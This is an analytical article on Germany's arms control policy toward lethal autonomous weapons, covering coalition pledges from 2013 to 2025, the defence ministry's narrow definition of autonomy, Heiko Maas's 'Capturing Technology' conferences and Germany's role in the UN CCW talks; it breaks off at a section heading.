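# Germany's arms control policy on military AI: Heiko Maas, the "Capturing Technology" initiative and what followed

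## What German governments promised on autonomous weapons, and what the words cover

Germany's arms control policy on military artificial intelligence (AI) rests largely on one promise, made by three governing coalitions in 2013, 2018 and 2021, to work internationally against weapons that operate outside human control. Heiko Maas, the Social Democrat who was foreign minister from 2018 to 2021, called for a ban at the United Nations and made new weapons technology a theme of German diplomacy under the title "Capturing Technology". The promise takes up only a sentence or two in each coalition agreement. How many weapons it covers depends on what "autonomous" and "control" mean, and the German government has used much narrower definitions than the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation that watches over the law of war.

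### The weapons, the forum and the ministries

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention once a person has activated them, though states dispute the exact wording of the definition. A remote-controlled drone doesn't count, no matter how much of the flying its software does, because a pilot still gives the order to fire.

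Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 member states. Sauer (2021) writes in *Stepping back from the brink* that its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unjustifiable suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and the rules are in protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Dahlmann and Dickow point out in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a March 2019 study for the Berlin research institute SWP, that the member states have agreed a preventive ban only on blinding lasers.

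Talks on LAWS began in 2014 as informal meetings, and since 2017 they have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all member states. The CCW works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. For this reason, states that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions eventually concluded treaties of their own outside the CCW. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), an alliance of non-governmental organisations, reported that at the GGE's April 2018 meeting France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new law.

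Germany's promise is in the coalition agreement, the programme that governing parties sign before they take office. It binds them politically, not legally. The Federal Foreign Office conducts the talks in Geneva and speaks for the government on them. The Bundestag printed the ministry's July 2018 reply to a long list of questions from Green members of parliament as *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018). The Ministry of Defence, which would buy and use the weapons, studies how the armed forces, the Bundeswehr, might use AI. It also runs a steering group that checks whether new weapons are lawful, a duty under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. In 2014 it wrote a definition of LAWS that limits what the pledge covers.

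### The pledges of 2013, 2018, 2021 and 2025

Dahlmann and Dickow give the 2013 pledge in English. The 2018 pledge is in the disarmament chapter of the coalition agreement *Ein neuer Aufbruch für Europa* (CDU, CSU and SPD, 2018). *New German “Traffic Light Coalition” Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action*, by the campaigners Küchenmeister, Brakel and Pletsch (2021), gives the 2021 pledge in English. The 2025 coalition agreement is *Verantwortung für Deutschland*, by CDU, CSU and SPD.

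| Agreement | Weapons concerned | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2013: CDU, CSU, SPD | "fully automated weapon systems", namely those that "exclude humans from the decision to the use of force" (Dahlmann and Dickow) | an "international ban" |
| 2018: CDU, CSU, SPD | "Autonome Waffensysteme, die der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind, lehnen wir ab." In English: We reject autonomous weapon systems that are beyond human disposal. | "Wir wollen sie weltweit ächten." In English: We want to outlaw them worldwide. |
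| 2021: SPD, Greens, FDP | "lethal autonomous weapon systems that are completely removed from human control" (Küchenmeister and colleagues) | "actively pushing for their international rejection" |
| 2025: CDU, CSU, SPD | no mention in the foreign and defence chapter | arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in general, as a long-term goal |

Most of the uncertainty in the 2018 text comes from two German words. *Verfügung* means having something at one's disposal, which is looser than control. A commander who can decide whether to launch a weapon has it at his disposal, even if he cannot influence what it does afterwards. *Ächten* (noun *Ächtung*) can mean to ban, outlaw or proscribe, and does not specify whether a treaty is to follow. Translations differ. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) has "ban them globally", while *Diplomats vs. Robots* (Rubner, 2020) has "condemn them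 worldwide". The surrounding text slightly supports the weaker reading, "condemn". Just before the pledge, the parties call for the use of explosive weapons in densely populated areas to be *geächtet* "in aller Deutlichkeit" (in all clarity), a phrase that suits a condemnation better than a treaty. For weapons of mass destruction, by contrast, they ask for "verifiable" disarmament.

The government's July 2018 reply to the Bundestag only partly clarifies what it meant by *Ächtung*. This remained the goal, but the government thought it "aktuell nicht durchsetzbar", not achievable at present, because CCW members disagreed so widely. As a first step it would seek a mandate to negotiate a political declaration, a joint statement that commits states without being a treaty, so *Ächtung* must mean more than such a declaration. Yet when the Greens asked whether Germany would press for a mandate to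 negotiate a ban treaty from 2019, the government referred them to an earlier answer about its joint proposals with France, and those did not include a treaty. It also planned no national law to carry out the pledge. Dahlmann and Dickow understood from Maas's statements that the long-term aim was a binding ban.

Between 2013 and 2018 the parties also replaced "fully automated" with "autonomous". Dahlmann and Dickow treat this as the adoption of the more common term, and it was probably no more than that. But the Ministry of Defence defines a fully automatic system as one that is not autonomous. Under that definition, the new pledge no longer covered existing machines, only ones that did not exist.

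The 2021 coalition agreement disappointed campaigners because politicians had promised them more. During the election campaign, Kevin Kühnert, deputy chairman of the SPD, and Katja Keul of the Greens had both committed to a ban binding under international law. The Green manifesto called for binding regulation of autonomy in weapons and a binding ban on applications that violate ethical principles or international law. Rubner records that in opposition the Greens had gone further, joining the Left Party in calling for a treaty among willing states, outside the CCW if necessary. The coalition agreement contained neither "legally binding" nor "meaningful human control", the phrase that many states and organisations use for the standard they want. Küchenmeister and colleagues complained that the new government "merely rejects" the weapons.

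"Lethal" and "completely" were new to the coalition text, but the previous government had been using both qualifiers for years. In July 2018, answering questions from Keul and other members, it limited its entire reply to conceivable future LAWS that are "gänzlich" (entirely) beyond the human power to decide over life and death. Three years later the Greens signed an agreement with much the same restriction. The word "completely" matters because almost any remaining human role, such as launching the weapon or choosing the area it searches, is enough to show that humans are not completely excluded.

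The foreign and defence chapter of the 2025 coalition agreement between the CDU, CSU and SPD does not mention autonomous weapons, although the earlier coalition had put its pledge in that part of its own agreement. The parties instead promised to promote AI and unmanned systems, "auch kampffähige" (including ones capable of combat), and bring them into the Bundeswehr. The omission leaves the governing parties without a specific promise to voters on autonomous weapons, but it does not cancel Germany's existing policy. Only a few months earlier, a working paper by Germany (2024) had described the expert group to the CCW's members as the key international forum on the subject.

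### What Germany counted as autonomous

Altmann (2019), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, gave a Bundestag subcommittee the text of the ministry's 2014 definition. Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, had obtained it from the ministry directly, and the ministry confirmed in October 2019 that it still applied. Under this definition a weapon is a LAWS only if it meets all of these conditions:

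- its main purpose is to use lethal force against persons alone;
- it perceives its surroundings and its own inner state, assesses the situation, decides, acts rationally, evaluates the result and learns from it;
- it does all of this without any human influence or control.

The ministry contrasted this with a "fully automatic or highly automated" system, which has a fixed set of inputs, rules and outputs, does not define its own tasks, and behaves largely predictably.

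Germany gave the GGE a similar text in April 2018. It rejected weapons designed primarily to kill or otherwise harm people and to sense, reason, decide, act, evaluate and learn completely independently of human interaction or control. Germany described an autonomous system as one that perceives its environment, evaluates a changing situation without reference to pre-defined goals, reasons about the best approach and acts on its conclusions, all with no human involvement once it is in operation. In a sentence critics have quoted ever since, Germany stated that the ability to learn and develop self-awareness "constitutes an indispensable attribute" for calling a function or a weapon autonomous.

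The wording makes both learning and self-awareness conditions rather than examples. How demanding the self-awareness condition is remains debatable. The ministry's version requires only that a machine perceive its "inner state", which a fuel sensor might satisfy, and the drafters in Geneva may have meant something equally modest. If so, "self-awareness" was a poor choice of word. Altmann, translating it into German, considered both *Selbsterfahrung* (experience of oneself) and *Selbstbewusstsein* (self-consciousness).

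Altmann raised three objections. A definition limited to weapons against persons leaves out weapons against objects, even though people may be inside them. The requirement of learning excludes every system that follows a fixed program. The requirement of self-awareness postpones the arrival of LAWS indefinitely, since Altmann did not expect AI to become self-aware in the proper sense for a long time. He argued that within five to ten years states could field many weapons that choose and attack targets without human control but neither learn nor are self-aware. He expected these weapons to endanger the law of war, drive an arms race and make crises harder to control. A ban on Germany's terms would not cover them, and would forbid a machine that no army was known to be planning. Rubner reports that another researcher, giving evidence at a later Bundestag hearing, also criticized the ministry's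 definition as too narrow.

Other states proposed similar definitions at the same April 2018 meeting. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, China proposed five features for any definition, including total autonomy, the impossibility of stopping the weapon and a capacity to evolve by itself. Belgium's proposal also included total autonomy in the lethal decision. The meeting summary by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a "complex adaptive self-learning mode" among the attributes that delegations suggested.

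In its July 2018 reply, the government said it understood the CCW's term not to cover weapons with autonomous sub-functions, and named systems for bomb disposal, mine clearance and military protection. It gave no real argument for drawing the line there. According to Dahlmann and Dickow, the reason is that a broad definition might force states to give up weapons they already own, which most CCW members, including Germany, refuse to do. For weapons the term does not cover, the government relied on existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians, and on testing before a weapon enters service.

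The distinction also simplified cooperation with France. The Greens asked whether France's plan to invest 100 million euros a year in AI for weapons was consistent with the two countries' joint position. The government answered that it was, because France had spoken out against LAWS and this did not rule out research on AI for weapons with autonomous functions or sub-functions.

The worry about existing air defence is reasonable, since these systems protect soldiers from incoming fire that no human could react to in time, but addressing it does not require a definition built on self-awareness. Altmann would have used a broad definition with an explicit exception for short-range defences. Dahlmann and Dickow mention exempting systems older than a cut-off date, though they note that software updates could make an exempt weapon more autonomous. German policy later changed somewhat. By 2019 Germany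 was among the states arguing that regulation might not need agreement on every part of a definition, and in 2021, according to SWP (2022), it backed a French proposal that separates fully from partially autonomous systems.

### Two weapons tested against the wordings

The first example is a gun battery that protects a camp against rockets and mortar bombs. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, radar detects an incoming projectile, a computer calculates its path, and the gun fires without a further command. The crew watches and can switch it off. Systems of this kind have existed for decades, according to a working paper from the Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS).

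The second weapon is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target. Once in the air, the Israeli Harpy searches for a radar station, locks onto it and attacks with no human control. The BAKS paper reports that experts unanimously regard the Harpy as an existing LAWS. In this example, nobody can call the weapon back.

None of the German pledges bans anything by itself. The test is which weapon a treaty would catch if its drafters copied the wording.

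| Wording | Gun battery in automatic mode | Loitering munition against radars |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 pledge | Banned if "decision" means each shot; allowed if it means switching on the mode | Banned if "decision" means the attack; allowed if it means the launch |
| 2018 pledge | Allowed: the crew can switch it off | Unclear: humans dispose of it until launch, not after |
| 2021 pledge | Allowed | Probably allowed: a human launches it, so the removal is not complete |
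| Ministry of Defence, 2014 | Allowed: aimed at objects, does not learn | Allowed, for the same reasons |
| German statement to the GGE, 2018 | Allowed | Allowed |
| ICRC definition (selects and attacks targets without human intervention) | Banned unless the treaty makes an exception | Banned |
| Campaigners' proposal for the 2021 agreement | Allowed under binding rules | Allowed under binding rules, since its targets are not human |

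The 2025 agreement has no wording to test. The ICRC row shows what would happen if states banned everything that fits the ICRC's definition, but the ICRC does not ask for such a ban. Its current position (ICRC 2026) is that a treaty should prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate all others. The campaigners likewise proposed a ban on weapons that operate unpredictably and can select human targets, with binding rules for the rest. States later debated this two-tier approach in Geneva.

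Suppose the second weapon hunted people instead of radars, using recognition software that its developers had trained beforehand and then frozen. The restriction to persons would no longer exempt it. But because it does not learn in flight and has no self-awareness, it would count as automated under both the ministry's definition and Germany's 2018 statement, and a ban in those terms would permit it. This is hard to reconcile with the government's declaration in the July 2018 reply that it rejects weapons which take the decision to use force against persons away from humans.

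The same gap explains how the government could tell the Bundestag that the Bundeswehr had no autonomous or even partially autonomous weapons. The government said that all the Bundeswehr's weapons were either remote-controlled or automated, meaning that they follow pre-programmed algorithms. The BAKS paper rejects the related habit of contrasting defences that engage targets "only reactively" with "autonomous" attackers. Functionally, both select a target and fire.

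### The case for defining human control first

Dahlmann and Dickow thought Germany was wrong to start from the word "autonomy", because autonomy does not come in clear degrees. Assistance software already filters what an operator sees and proposes options, so a human may formally take a decision that a program has largely prepared. The steps towards an attack may also be spread across a network that contains no single autonomous robot. A definition of the autonomous machine will miss such cases. They also distrusted verbs like "decide" and "evaluate", which describe what people want a machine to do rather than how it works. The ministry's definition consists largely of such verbs.

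Dahlmann and Dickow proposed starting with the human's role. Control is meaningful, in the sense that gained ground in the CCW, when operators know enough about the situation, can realistically assess what the weapon is doing and what will follow, and can intervene if necessary while it selects and engages a target. Their legal reason is that the law of war requires judgements, such as whether harm to civilians is proportionate to the military aim, and makes people responsible for them. Their ethical reason is that a machine does not understand what it means to kill, and the person it targets becomes a data point, which they held to be incompatible with the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of Germany's constitution.

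A government that wants to outlaw weapons without human control has to define human control, or nobody can tell what it wants to outlaw. They therefore asked the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence to work out a definition together and set it down in a strategy document, much as the US Department of Defense had done in its Directive 3000.09. The Ministry of Defence would have a central role as the potential user. The document would also set political and legal limits for autonomous functions in the Bundeswehr's weapons and keep military research within them. It could then serve as the basis for a debate in parliament and strengthen Germany's efforts to reach a common European Union position.

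They overstated one premise when they wrote that Germany had no working definition of LAWS, since it had presented one in Geneva eleven months earlier. Their main point still holds, because that definition describes the machine and doesn't specify how much control a human must keep. The government partly agreed, having told the Bundestag that minimum standards of effective human control were central to the talks in Geneva. But when the Greens asked whether it had guidelines on how much autonomy its own weapons might have, it answered only that humans must keep the power to decide over life and death.

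Some cases would have remained hard even with a definition of control. Under the standard that Dahlmann and Dickow describe, it is again unclear whether the gun battery is under human control, because its crew can switch it off but can hardly assess individual shots in the seconds available. They note that air defence works in simple and clearly structured surroundings, which is a reason to treat it more leniently, but they do not say how simple the surroundings must be.

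## How Maas's Foreign Office made the case for new arms control

SWP presented Dahlmann and Dickow's study alongside "Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control", a conference that the Foreign Office held in Berlin on 15 March 2019. Maas's opening address came closer to their advice than the coalition agreement had, because he wanted states to agree on human control first and on a ban later. In the address, which the ministry published as *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas* (Maas, 2019), he argued that autonomous weapons, missiles, cyber attacks and biotechnology all required new arms control.

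### The argument of March 2019

Maas began with Fritz Haber, the German chemist whose work on ammonia made artificial fertiliser possible and who helped the army use poison gas in the First World War. Haber reportedly hoped that gas would shorten the war and save lives. Maas concluded that nobody should expect new weapons to contain wars. He also concluded that Germany, as a high-tech exporter, could not try to stop technology and had to control it. His main point was that states banned poison gas only in 1925, after tens of thousands of soldiers had died from it, and he feared that they would be too late again.

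The example has limits as an argument for early rules. An 1899 Hague declaration, which Germany had accepted, already forbade projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. Maas himself named Syria as a place where the ban was failing again. Early rules achieve little if states can evade them, and he said almost nothing about how to check compliance with new ones.

He then explained why the new technologies are harder to contain than conventional arms. A hacker needs little more than a computer, and dangerous pathogens are harder to guard than a munitions depot. Many of the technologies also operate in legal grey areas between peace and war.

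Meanwhile, the old treaties were eroding. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union had given up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Fox News' *Europeans urge Russia to return to arms control treaty* reports that Washington had given notice of withdrawal a month before the conference, citing Russian violations. Maas urged Moscow to comply but thought the prospects were bleak, partly because neither Washington nor Moscow wanted to be bound while China, North Korea, India and Pakistan built up such missiles. He therefore concluded that treaties between two powers were no longer enough and that China had to share responsibility.

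Maas told those who thought arms control had no place in such tense times that it was realpolitik, because rivals accept limits once they see that limits serve them better than an arms race. By the same reasoning, a state that expects to win the race has little reason to sign a treaty. In November 2018, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States, which were all investing heavily in autonomous weapons, refused to back treaty negotiations, according to Cyprus Mail's *World must keep lethal weapons under human control, Germany says* (2019).

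Maas's claim that rules were missing was truer of some fields than others. Jaura (2019) reports in *Germany Backs UN Chief in Countering Autonomous Weapons* that Maas said killer robots, cyber weapons and new biological agents had created scenarios with almost no internationally recognised rules. Yet the Biological Weapons Convention had banned an entire class of weapons since 1975, although biological arms control lacked a way to keep up with the science. Maas also acknowledged in the same speech that the UN and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) already had processes for cyberspace.

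### Four requests to other states

| Field | Danger Maas described | What he asked for | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Machines that kill on the basis of anonymous data; manipulation, miscalculation and automatic escalation into "flash wars" | Support for a principle of effective human control over all lethal weapons, as a major step towards a global ban on fully autonomous ones | The CCW, with progress in 2019 |
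| Missiles | Short-range missiles in the hands of armed groups; missiles so fast that people barely have time to think | An international dialogue on new missile technology and its spread | A new Missile Dialogue Initiative |
| Cyberspace | Attacks on trade, banks and aviation | Universal norms of behaviour, starting from interests that all states share | The UN and the OSCE |
| Biotechnology | Misuse of new procedures and open research by states, terrorists and criminals | A permanent body of experts to identify risks and advise states | The Biological Weapons Convention |

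These requests varied widely in how much they would have required of other governments. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would limit the weapons they could own, and cyber norms would restrict their actions in cyberspace. The missile proposal required only talks, while the biotechnology proposal required states to set up and fund an advisory body.

Maas used his strongest language on autonomous weapons, calling them an attack on human dignity and "the heart of our constitution". Partan (2019), in *Germany Seeks Control for New Weapons*, understood him to be calling for rules that would ban them. His wording was more cautious, as he put the principle of control first and did not say what legal form it should take. Wareham (2020), in *Report on Activities*, noted that he did not explicitly propose treaty negotiations. According to a Reuters dispatch that she reprinted, Maas was pushing a non-binding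 declaration because the United States, Russia and China opposed a ban.

Campaigners wanted more, and so did the German industry association BDI, whose members include arms makers such as Rheinmetall. It had urged the government to work for a treaty. In an Ipsos survey, 72 percent of Germans opposed autonomous weapons.

Maas's phrase "effective human control over all lethal weapons systems" covers far more than the 2018 pledge. It would apply to the gun battery and the loitering munition, which both fell outside Germany's definition of LAWS, although Maas did not say how much control would count as effective. He also called killer robots "already a frighteningly real prospect", which is hard to reconcile with the self-awareness that Germany's definition required.

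### The declaration of the three ministers

On the same day Maas issued a political declaration with Margot Wallström of Sweden and Stef Blok of the Netherlands. The three ministers pledged to work together to strengthen existing biological, chemical, conventional and nuclear arms control. In the passages that Jaura reproduces, they also called for:

- a close analysis of the good and bad effects of new technologies, to "identify the need for further regulation and new arms control arrangements";
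- a shared understanding of how technology may change warfare;
- more cooperation against the uncontrolled spread of weapons;
- full compliance with existing international law in the development and use of all weapons;
- talks with science and industry on ethical standards.

The only deadline in these passages was for Russia to return to compliance with the INF Treaty before August. The ministers did not say which technologies needed new rules, whether the rules should be binding, or where states should negotiate them. None of the passages mentioned autonomous weapons, human control or a ban. On these points the declaration was weaker than the speech Maas had given that morning, and a government that opposed any new treaty on autonomous weapons could have signed most of the declaration.

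Maas did not explain in his speeches why only three ministers signed the statement. He could find more partners for other texts. Fourteen foreign ministers, including France's, had signed the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Ministerial declaration by the Foreign Ministers of the like-minded group*, on conventional arms control in Europe, and fifteen signed a declaration on nuclear disarmament in Berlin in February 2020, which the German Federal Foreign Office published. The statement was most likely meant to come from the conference's hosts. Wallström and Blok had come to Berlin to support the conference, and Maas thanked them as committed advocates of the cause. France's absence is still notable because it was Germany's closest partner on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

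### Russia, NATO and nuclear arms

Two months later, Maas placed the theme within his wider security policy in a speech in Hamburg on 21 May (*Speech by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas*, 2019). He was speaking at an event of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH), with his counterparts from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania present. Maas described a dual strategy of deterrence and détente. Germany stood by NATO and had soldiers deployed to protect its eastern neighbours, but it would keep talking to Moscow even while Russia built up its nuclear, conventional and cyber forces. Arms control was the cooperative half of that strategy, and new technology was one of many items on the agenda.

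Maas turned to AI and robotics only after discussing nuclear weapons and conventional forces in Europe. In April 2019 Germany had put nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation back on the UN Security Council's agenda for the first time since 2012, and it had gathered a group of 24 states on conventional forces in Europe. On AI and robotics, Maas repeated the March formula on human control almost word for word. He also raised hypersonic missiles, biological weapons and warfare in space, the last of which had not been one of his four points. He promised to take these issues to the UN, NATO and the OSCE and to review progress at a second conference in 2020. The Foreign Office also funded an IFSH research project on arms control and emerging technologies with up to one million euros a year.

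### What changed by November 2020

Maas addressed the second conference on 6 November 2020 from quarantine at home. In his *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas* (2020), he again pointed to great-power rivalry, crumbling treaties and technology that shortens the time for decisions. The INF Treaty had already ended. He urged the United States and Russia to extend New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and again asked China to take part.

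Maas no longer called for a ban on autonomous weapons. He described them as a source of public fear and said that Germany had contributed to a first set of UN guiding principles on human accountability. He listed this among Germany's results, along with the conferences themselves, the Missile Dialogue Initiative and an EU sanctions regime against cyber attackers. The speech, given during a pandemic, did not mention biotechnology.

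Maas and his colleagues from the Czech Republic, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden made a new proposal, an EU "strategic process" on the responsible military use of new technologies. This moved the emphasis from weapons that states should not have to how states use the weapons they want. Neither conference speech contains the words "artificial intelligence", but a study that the Foreign Office funded as input showed what the process could mean for AI.

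*Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues, 2020) proposed that EU members hold three sets of expert talks. Lawyers would discuss how to review AI weapons and apply the law of war to them, others would work out shared ethical principles, and engineers would set standards for transparency and reliability. An ad hoc group of national experts would examine how the EU's recommendations for civilian AI might apply to armed forces. The study identified existing bodies that could host such work, including the European Defence Agency and the Council's working parties on international law and on disarmament.

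The paper warned against leaving the field to others, because a race between the United States and China might push Europeans to reconsider their own demand for human control. It also acknowledged that the EU has limited powers over armaments and arms control, so the plan depended on national governments that did not all see the risks the same way.

### One title for four different problems

The broad theme attracted about 450 diplomats and experts in 2019, and IFSH's *International Conference of the German Federal Foreign Office* puts attendance in 2020 at more than 1,000. The theme also allowed useful exchanges across fields. At an IFSH workshop in 2020, experts discussed how commercial satellite images and open-source software could help verify agreements, a subject the 2019 speech had hardly mentioned.

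Grouping missiles, cyber weapons, biotechnology and autonomous weapons together, however, offers little basis for negotiation, because each poses a different problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but an agreement on them is worth little without the few states that build the most advanced ones. Malicious code can be copied and sent around the world in a moment, as Maas pointed out, so cyber rules have to govern behaviour. Biological weapons are already banned, but it is unsettled who should monitor the laboratories. A rule on autonomous weapons would concern the human role in an attack, which inspectors can't determine by examining the hardware. The choice of forum also involves trade-offs. Liechtenstein (2019), in *Regulating new military technologies*, suggested the OSCE as a place to exchange information on new military technologies, but noted that China and India do not belong to it.

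Mölling and Schütz (2019) made a related criticism in *German Leadership in Arms Control*, which the Foreign Office had also funded. Cold War treaties set ceilings for tanks and aircraft. Modern forces depend on networks of sensors, command posts and weapons, often supplied by several allies, so counting any one type of weapon gives little idea of what those forces can do. They argued that trying to combine the old focus on equipment with such varied capabilities in one approach "seriously complicates" reform. They also thought that German disarmament rhetoric raised exaggerated hopes and put off the EU and NATO partners Berlin needed.

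This criticism applies better to missiles than to Maas's proposal on human control, which sets no ceiling and would cover both networks and single drones. The warning about allies was sound, since few governments signed in March.

The Foreign Office later narrowed the theme to AI and weapons of mass destruction for the third conference, which brought together 190 experts on 28 June 2024. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Rethinking Arms Control* (2024) describes concerns that AI could make biological and chemical agents easier to develop and could raise the risk of nuclear escalation if states used it in command systems. This theme is more coherent because AI causes the problem in each case.

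### What followed in each field

Outside the CCW, Maas's main effort on autonomous weapons was to gather political support. On 26 September 2019 he put the weapons on the agenda of the Alliance for Multilateralism, a Franco-German initiative, at a meeting of more than 50 foreign ministers in New York. The German Federal Foreign Office reported that ministers signed a declaration backing the guiding principles from Geneva. The declaration widened support for the Geneva talks but added no new rules. The same day, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots replied in *Only a new ban treaty will prevent a future of killer robots* (2019) that ministers should launch treaty negotiations at once.

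A phrase from the European plan reappeared in February 2025, when the EU gave a statement on "Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies" to an OSCE forum in Vienna (EU 2025). There is no sign that Maas's proposal led to a common EU standard for military AI.

Maas opened the missile dialogue on 18 October 2019, telling participants from China, Russia, India, Pakistan, the United States, Europe and the Middle East that he wanted a "clearing house" for ideas (*Speech by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas*, 2019). The London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies ran it as a three-year project with Foreign Office support, according to the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP. Wright (2022), who managed the project, described it as "Track 1.5", meaning that officials and outside experts meet informally. It was still running in May 2022.

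No agreement on missiles followed. *Hypersonic Weapons and International Law* (2026), a University of Copenhagen paper, has a section on the lack of effective arms control for these weapons. Germany's priorities had also changed. Defence Industry Europe's *UK and Germany advance deep precision strike missile programme* describes a joint project to strengthen long-range deterrence.

The only result Maas claimed in cyberspace was the EU sanctions regime. It is useful because it lets Europeans punish attackers, but it does not establish the universal norms he had asked for in 2019, which needed the consent of the states that Europeans suspect of the attacks. In 2020 he named no result from the UN or OSCE processes.

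Biotechnology, the point Maas dropped, has come closest to producing a new institution. At their 2022 review conference, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) decided to develop a mechanism to assess scientific developments and advise them (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the proposed design as a body open to all members plus a smaller committee that writes the reports. This resembles what Maas had requested, but that does not prove Germany brought it about.

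The mechanism is not in place either. The working group failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes progress on reporting schedules in August 2026, but also deep disputes over controls on transfers of biological material and technology. The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the 2027 review conference.

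## Germany in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

In Geneva, Maas inherited a joint position with France that aimed at a political declaration, and he kept to it while publicly calling for a ban. Germany began proposing that the CCW prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest only towards the end of his term. The CCW's consensus rule limited both approaches, and Russia used it to block treaty negotiations in November 2026.

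### The declaration France and Germany proposed

France and Germany made their proposal in a working paper for the first GGE meeting in November 2017, four months before Maas took office. States would declare that humans should take the ultimate decisions on lethal force and keep sufficient control over their weapons. They would also affirm that international law applies fully to LAWS, that humans remain accountable, and that governments should review the legality of new weapons. The two countries suggested a politically binding code of conduct and a committee of technical experts as later steps. In 2018 they submitted a draft of the declaration to the talks.

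Germany started with a declaration mainly because, as the government told the Bundestag in July 2018, CCW members disagreed too widely for a ban. A declaration also kept Germany aligned with France, which had rejected negotiations on new law that April. And it postponed the dispute over definitions, since a state can affirm that humans must keep control without settling which weapons are outside human control.

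In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile went further than France and Germany and proposed that the CCW negotiate a legally binding instrument on human control. Campaigners objected that the Franco-German declaration would delay a ban, because governments opposed to new law could sign it and treat the matter as closed. Germany could correctly reply that the treaty proposal had no chance under the CCW's consensus rule, but the declaration needed consensus too, and the CCW never adopted it.

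### What the guiding principles took from it

The eleven guiding principles that CCW members adopted in November 2019 include parts of the draft. The experts had agreed on ten of them in 2018 and later added one on the interaction between humans and machines.

| Franco-German proposal | Guiding principles of 2019 |
|---|---|
| International law applies fully to LAWS | Included |
| Governments review new weapons | Included, as a duty under existing law |
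| Humans remain accountable | Included: accountability cannot pass to machines |
| Humans take the ultimate decisions on lethal force and keep sufficient control | Only in part: humans stay responsible for decisions, and weapons operate within a "responsible chain of human command and control" |
| Code of conduct | Not included |
| Committee of technical experts | Not included |

The German Federal Foreign Office's press release on the agreement, *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019), fairly credits the Franco-German draft with many of the proposals in the final text. Maas went further and spoke of consensus on "red lines", and the ministry called the principles "the first politically binding regulations".

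The principles are "politically binding" only in a loose sense. Governments adopted them by consensus, so others can criticize them for ignoring what they endorsed. But the experts had affirmed the principles as guidance for their own further work, without prejudice to future discussions, and not as a commitment about how to build or use weapons. Where the principles use the word "must", they largely restate duties that states already had. None of them forbids a weapon or sets a minimum of human control, so it is wrong to call them "red lines".

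In the same decision, members gave themselves until their 2021 review conference to draft a normative framework with a final list of principles and some operational guidelines. To help, Germany held the Berlin Forum, an online meeting of delegates and experts, on 1 and 2 April 2020, and discussed the subject again at Maas's second conference that November. These meetings were of some use in a year when the pandemic disrupted the sessions in Geneva, but they could not make decisions. The review conference of December 2021 produced no framework and told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

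### From a declaration to two tiers

Germany had meanwhile backed the French distinction between fully and partially autonomous systems. In July 2022 it joined Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a working paper that assigned each group its own rules:

- **Prohibition:** States would outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.
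- **Regulation:** States could keep other lethal weapons with autonomous functions if they preserved human responsibility and appropriate human control, and reduced risks through measures such as testing and training.

The first tier is about as narrow as the pledge in the 2021 coalition agreement, because a weapon with almost any remaining human role falls outside the tier.

The second tier was the main change. It would impose new rules on the gun battery and the radar-hunting loitering munition, which Germany had left to existing law in 2018, and on the drone that hunts people with frozen recognition software. Campaigners would put that drone in the first tier because it selects human targets, whereas Germany and its partners would leave it in the second as long as a commander remained responsible for it. The disagreement is smaller than in 2018, when Germany did not want any new rules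 for such a weapon.

Germany supported the same combination of prohibitions and regulations in its submission to the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on LAWS. That November, it told CCW members that it would keep working within the CCW for "an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons systems" and for regulation of weapons with autonomous functions. It insisted that states develop, deploy and use weapons only within a framework of human control, and it welcomed the discussion of unintended bias in the software, including gender bias. Germany did not specify whether the prohibition should take the form of a treaty. This left room for a prohibition that is not legally binding, although it is hard to see how one could be effective.

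Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists another joint paper submitted by Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and others.

Germany was more cautious about the UN General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority to pass. It voted for Austria's 2023 and 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons. But it thanked Austria in particular for underlining the central role of the GGE in the text, and hoped that the meeting planned for New York in 2025 would "complement" the work in Geneva. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* records that Germany spoke at that meeting. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a further resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. Given its earlier votes, Germany was probably one of them.

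### The 42 states of September 2025

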